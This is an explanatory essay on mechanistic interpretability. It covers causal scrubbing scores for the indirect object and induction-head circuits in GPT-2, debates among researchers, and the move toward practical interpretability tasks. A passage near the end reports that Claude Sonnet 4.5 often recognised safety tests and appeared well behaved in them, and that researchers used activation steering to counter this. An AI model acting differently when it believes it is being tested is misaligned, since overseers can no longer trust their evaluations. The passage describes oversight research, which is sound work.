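Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, the circuit matched the model's choice on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the prompts the model got wrong, the circuit chose the correct name. The circuit's high average score therefore does little to explain why the model sometimes fails.

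They then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors. Adding 63 head-position pairs raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on a separate test set, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions with a similar structure reached at most 41%. The chosen additions also helped under resampling, raising agreement on correct answers from 91.4% to 97.7%. This supports Variengien's guess that many paths outside the circuit matter.

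Some of the omitted heads carry information about the object. In one prompt, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, but the model predicts "Courtney". The researchers replaced the added heads' information about the object with information from a version of the prompt about a snack. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 errors that the additions had reproduced. The three-step algorithm uses only names, so it cannot account for this effect.

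### Other prompts and other circuits

The explanation may also be specific to the kind of sentence. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the task, for instance by adding a third person, changing active sentences to passive ones or replacing names with letters. They found a circuit for each variant automatically and tested it on other variants. In GPT-2 small, they compared seven pairs of variants. In six pairs, the circuit for one variant worked on the other variant's prompts, but not the reverse. In the seventh, neither circuit worked on the other variant's prompts. These results make it less likely that one circuit explains every form of the task, although they did not come from tests of the published circuit.

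Wang and colleagues had already found prompts that make the model err more often. They added a sentence that repeats the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence that introduces the two names and the one to be completed. Both names then occur twice, so the three-step algorithm has no name left to output. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence.

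Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on similar prompts:

| Mentions of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The circuit did better than the model because the test's mean ablation blocks the route from the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads. The circuit therefore detects only the repetition of "John" and always suppresses that name, which is the wrong answer. When Nainani and colleagues restored the route by adding ten connections, without changing the 26 heads, the score fell from 129% to 77%. The original score was thus a sign that the circuit lacked connections the model uses.

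A score above 100% is good if the aim is to find the parts of a model that help with a task, but bad if the aim is to reproduce what the model does. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore measure success at each aim separately in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes this task. They also point out that the choice of replacement prompt largely defines the task. If the replacement swaps one name for a random one, the test measures whether the model ranks the right name above a random one, which is different from whether it produces the right name.

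Miller and colleagues found that smaller choices also affect the published circuit's score. It was higher when the subject came first in the sentence, when they computed the averages for mean ablation from more prompts, and when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged these instead of dividing one average by the other. Scores for individual prompts varied widely even under mean ablation, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the wide spread in Variengien's results is not unique to causal scrubbing.

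Even a perfect score would not show that a circuit is the only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) found two sets of connections in GPT-2 that each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Choosing the right name is an easier standard than matching the model's logit difference. The search also selected connections that work well when all others are set to zero, and the intact model may use them differently.

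## How the shortfall was interpreted

In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood describes the low induction score as not very surprising, and the induction researchers it asked had guessed roughly right. The indirect object identification score was more disappointing, because the 87% faithfulness score had given Variengien a higher opinion of the circuit. Researchers then disagreed about why the scores fell so far short and how much that mattered.

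### Incomplete explanations

Shlegeris came to see the work mainly as evidence against the explanations. In a review posted under *Causal Scrubbing* about a year later, he said its core contribution was a set of negative results. He wrote that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had claimed, and he called the results on indirect object identification "mediocre". He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and he did not expect anyone to.

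A reviewer of Redwood Research's post about the indirect object work also concluded from Variengien's scores that the circuit was probably incomplete. The reviewer added that Wang and colleagues could not have known this at the time, since their circuit had inspired causal scrubbing.

Wang and colleagues had expected gaps in the circuit. When a reader asked what it might lack, they suggested that the object being given matters. Someone can give a bone to a dog, but a kiss more plausibly goes to a person, so the parts of the model that handle such meanings should interfere with the circuit. Some of the heads that Zhang and colleagues later found missing from the circuit carry information about the object.

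Chris Olah of Anthropic disagreed with the negative reading of the induction result. He had co-written *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the 2021 paper behind the two-head account. A critic had cited Redwood's results as evidence that induction heads also do a good deal besides induction. Olah replied with the example of a neuron that a researcher takes for a golden retriever detector, but that actually detects floppy ears on several breeds of dog. The researcher's theory was wrong, but the neuron still does only one thing. He thought Redwood had similarly refined the description of induction heads and had not shown that they do many unrelated things.

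Olah also said that the refinements were unsurprising. The 2021 paper had presented the two-head circuit as the minimal way to build an induction head, and he and his coauthors had always thought that such heads could match longer patterns. The paper had also introduced induction heads as a kind of copying head, so some general copying was unsurprising too.

Olah did concede that his team had misunderstood the induction heads in its own two-layer models because of a bug in a software library he had written. The bug affected the calculation of Frobenius norms, which measure the overall size of a matrix, and led the team to believe that the head it studied used only the simplest form of matching. Olah expected longer matching from induction heads in general, but his team had missed the extra complexity in the same kind of small model that Redwood tested.

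Redwood's repairs mostly fit Olah's reading. They changed the account of how information reaches the induction heads and what determines where these heads attend, but none of them required the heads to have an unrelated function.

However, Redwood measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to help, so its experiments could reveal little about what the heads do elsewhere. The critic agreed on reflection that the scrubbing results did not address that question. Olah's own evidence that induction heads mainly do induction came from informally examining their behaviour on many random examples of text.

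Olah worried less about incomplete explanations than about ones that hold only on a narrow range of text. Early in his time at Anthropic, he had studied how language models do arithmetic by giving them only arithmetic expressions. He quickly found interesting patterns, but his explanation failed when he returned to the full range of training text. The components he had identified did other things there, and these were often their main function. The same concern applies to the indirect object test, since all its prompts come from 15 templates. Olah said he might even prefer to train a toy model on a narrow task, because an explanation of that model would at least cover everything it had learned.

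Neel Nanda, who had worked on the induction research at Anthropic before moving to DeepMind (Filan, 2023), took the opposite view of narrow tasks. In his review of the indirect object work, he argued that a component often does different things in different contexts, and that a narrow task lets researchers ignore its other roles. He considered this less ambitious than explaining a component on all text, but perhaps good enough for finding out why a model fails. He also valued the circuit for revealing unexpected components, such as the backup and negative name movers. A single example is enough to show that these exist, however incomplete the circuit is.

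*Some common confusion about induction heads* describes the two-head mechanism as probably the best short description of these heads, in the sense that no other choice of a single path for each input would recover more loss. But many other paths are also in use, and their function is unclear, so the essay leaves open whether the description is "mostly true but missing details" or "only a small part of what's going on".

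### Whether induction heads exist

The disagreement came up again in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 dialogue among Greenblatt, Nanda, Shlegeris and others. Nanda cited induction heads as a sign that models have a structure people can understand. Another participant replied that induction heads do not exist, if the term means heads whose behaviour induction explains well.

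The participants then tried to quantify the shortfall. One guessed that, on his favourite measure, the hypothesis might be less than 1% of an explanation. Another doubted that this was true of small attention-only models. They also considered a more concrete test, which replaces the heads with a program that performs strict induction and uses mean ablation as the baseline. The estimate for this test was 10–20% of the loss, which a participant from Redwood thought was about right given the causal scrubbing results. Redwood's published score was 35%, but that was on a different test, with tokens chosen to suit induction.

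Some heads looked strongly like induction heads and others looked irrelevant to induction, and Nanda thought this ruled out the possibility that models are incomprehensible inside. He did not necessarily believe that any head does only induction, or that anyone fully understood the mechanism. The 2021 paper had multiplied out a head's weights and found that one of the resulting terms performed induction, which left open what the other terms did. Nanda's opponents agreed that models have more structure than a random network, but they thought explanations had to meet a much higher standard than that.

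### Whether the test is too strict

When Redwood first published causal scrubbing, Nanda welcomed it but worried that it set too high a standard for what counts as a real circuit.

Redwood acknowledged that causal scrubbing is too strict in one way. It swaps two activations only if the hypothesis treats them as exactly equivalent, so if a component encodes a continuous quantity, such as a length, activations from two inputs with almost the same length can't be swapped. Redwood called this inconsistent with its willingness to accept hypotheses that preserved performance only roughly, and it had begun work on a version that allows approximate swaps. But this strictness can't explain the low scores for induction and indirect objects, because those hypotheses specified only which paths matter, not what values the activations encode.

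In the 2023 dialogue, Nanda gave a different reason to distrust low scores, which was that part of the lost performance might come from clumsy ablations and not from a missing algorithm. Mean ablation can upset the model's internal rescaling of activations, and resampling can bring in odd information from the other text. A head may also cancel part of another head's output, so replacing one of them disturbs the balance. A participant replied that he saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation could be wrong. Nanda was open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which might remove such side effects.

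Later results on the indirect object circuit give Nanda's suggestion some support. The same 26 heads scored far lower under resampling than under mean ablation, and Ahmad and colleagues found heads that oppose one another in the intact model. But the higher mean-ablation score isn't necessarily the right one. If a head outside the circuit harms performance when it carries information from another prompt, the model uses that head's information, and a complete explanation should include it.

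Explanations can do well on this kind of test. In reply to Shlegeris's review, a commenter reported applying a hand-written version of causal scrubbing to explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face), and the explanations held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability puzzles. But the commenter agreed that people avoided the method partly because their explanations kept turning out to be not very faithful.

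The method can also be too lenient. Suppose a model has a rule of thumb that works on some inputs, and other components that suppress the rule where it would mislead. On inputs where the rule works, those components only reduce performance. A hypothesis that omits them therefore scores too well, and the researcher may not notice other missing parts. Redwood gave the negative name movers as an example of such components. It suggested letting an opponent add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would change the score most, which would force the researcher to account for every mechanism that matters.

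### What the percentages mean

A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he said. He could not tell whether a given score meant that an explanation was basically wrong or that it was mostly right but missed many small factors.

He recalled the scores for induction and the parentheses classifier as "numbers like 20% and 50%", but the published figures for the main hypotheses are 35% and 72%. The correction doesn't change his argument, because he said he would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct at something like 95%. With scores well below that, he thought it plausible that the explanations were good enough for making AI systems safe, but also that they were so incomplete as to be useless. When Redwood began these experiments, he had been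 confident that the gaps were a serious problem, but he had since become much less sure.

The parentheses classifier shows how misleading a percentage can be. Its most detailed explanation recovered 72% of the loss, but a Redwood researcher later pointed out that the scrubbed model did worse than a model that ignores its input. About 26% of the test strings were balanced. A model that always gives a 26% probability of "balanced" has a loss of

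−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573,

while the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22. A score of 72% at that loss implies a baseline of about 4.4, so the constant guess would itself have scored about 87%. That is well above the full explanation and close to the 88% and 84% of the two simpler versions.

The researcher still considered the explanation meaningful. The original model is extremely confident, so each error that scrubbing introduces is heavily penalized. The researcher expected the scrubbed model to do much better than the constant guess if its outputs were rescaled to be suitably less confident. A critic replied that nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without extensive justification.

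This problem comes from using shuffled labels as the baseline, so it does not apply to the induction and indirect object scores, which use different baselines.

The reviewer who had called the indirect object circuit incomplete raised another problem, which affects circuit research on real models in general. Suppose random guessing on some task gives a loss of 10 nats, the model's loss is 2.1, and the explanation brings the loss to 2.6. Then

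loss recovered = (10 − 2.6) / (10 − 2.1) ≈ 93.7%.

In this invented example, a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might achieve a loss of 2.6. If only the largest models show the behaviour of interest, the missing 6.3% could contain all of it, even though the explanation looks nearly complete. A high percentage is therefore not enough when most of the scale measures things that much weaker models can already do.

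One of Nanda's opponents made a similar calculation in the 2023 dialogue. He estimated, without checking carefully, that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than about 98% of its performance, relative to a predictor based on simple word frequencies, would capture only the abilities of GPT-3.5. He therefore wanted explanations of large models to recover about 99%. Nanda found the point compelling, but he thought the gap between the two models came mostly from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, which researchers could study directly, rather than from a small improvement everywhere. He also expected models to consist largely of many simple rules that interact in messy ways, which would make 99% very hard to reach.

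In a comment on the dialogue, John Wentworth also called 99% a reasonable everyday standard, but he thought researchers could make progress without a full mechanism. He argued that finding a small set of variables that almost completely determines some part of a model's behaviour is already useful, because it rules out the influence of everything else.

### From faithfulness to usefulness

Redwood had written in *Causal Scrubbing* that it expected the method to be a big part of its future interpretability work, but it gave up interpretability research within months. In his review, Shlegeris credited the negative results with this decision, which he was glad Redwood had made. He wished Redwood had never tried to produce faithful explanations. He also thought the results had influenced few people outside Redwood, because the method was awkward to implement, made explanations look bad, and addressed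 a question that most researchers in the field were not asking.

He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them instead. At first he wanted to keep causal scrubbing as a guide for finding explanations, which researchers would then test on a practical task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. He compared this to language models, which developers train to predict text but judge largely by how well they write. In the later review he dropped the faithfulness score altogether. He recommended tasks such as getting good performance from a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, or detecting when an AI has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work.

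The indirect object circuit had already passed a small test of this kind. Wang and colleagues used it to predict that repeating the indirect object would cause GPT-2 small to make mistakes, and it did. One of them found such prompts after only about an hour of thought. But the team admitted in Redwood Research's post that they could have found the prompts without the circuit, after more trial and error. A practical test therefore needs to compare what people can achieve with and without the explanation.

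Nanda later moved in the same direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from late 2025, he said his team had turned away from near-complete reverse engineering. The team now looks for proxy tasks, which researchers can measure on today's models and which resemble something they will eventually need to do. When team members follow their curiosity, they aim to check after about two weeks whether the work helps with such a task.

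His main example came from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared perfectly behaved in safety tests but had often realised that it was being tested. The researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user. Subtracting this difference made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, so they could evaluate it properly again without having to explain how it recognises tests.

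Nanda's team had learned a similar lesson from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as combinations of a small number of features. In the first half of 2024, the team mostly tried to improve scores for how well these features reconstructed the model, and he felt that this taught them little. Practical tasks were more informative. They showed that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but that simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

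In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested interpretability tools at Anthropic using the kind of comparison that the indirect object prompts had lacked. They collected unexpected behaviours, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading parameter names. For each one, an AI agent edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour then occurred. A second agent saw the original transcript and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, this agent could make five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder.

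None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone, with either target model or any of the three families of predictor. The tools sometimes helped, as in the coding example, where one showed that the model was treating the task as generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the parameter names. In other cases the output left out the relevant information or misled the agent. It usually described both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that might have caused it, which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never stated whether the feature caused the behaviour.

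Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of these behaviours were simple, whereas Anthropic often uses such tools to study more sophisticated behaviour or what a model believed at the time. They also did not test circuit explanations like the two that Redwood scrubbed, which are explicit claims about cause and effect inside the model. For such claims, they recommend experiments that change the prompt or the activations, and they treat a tool's reading of the activations as only suggestive evidence.
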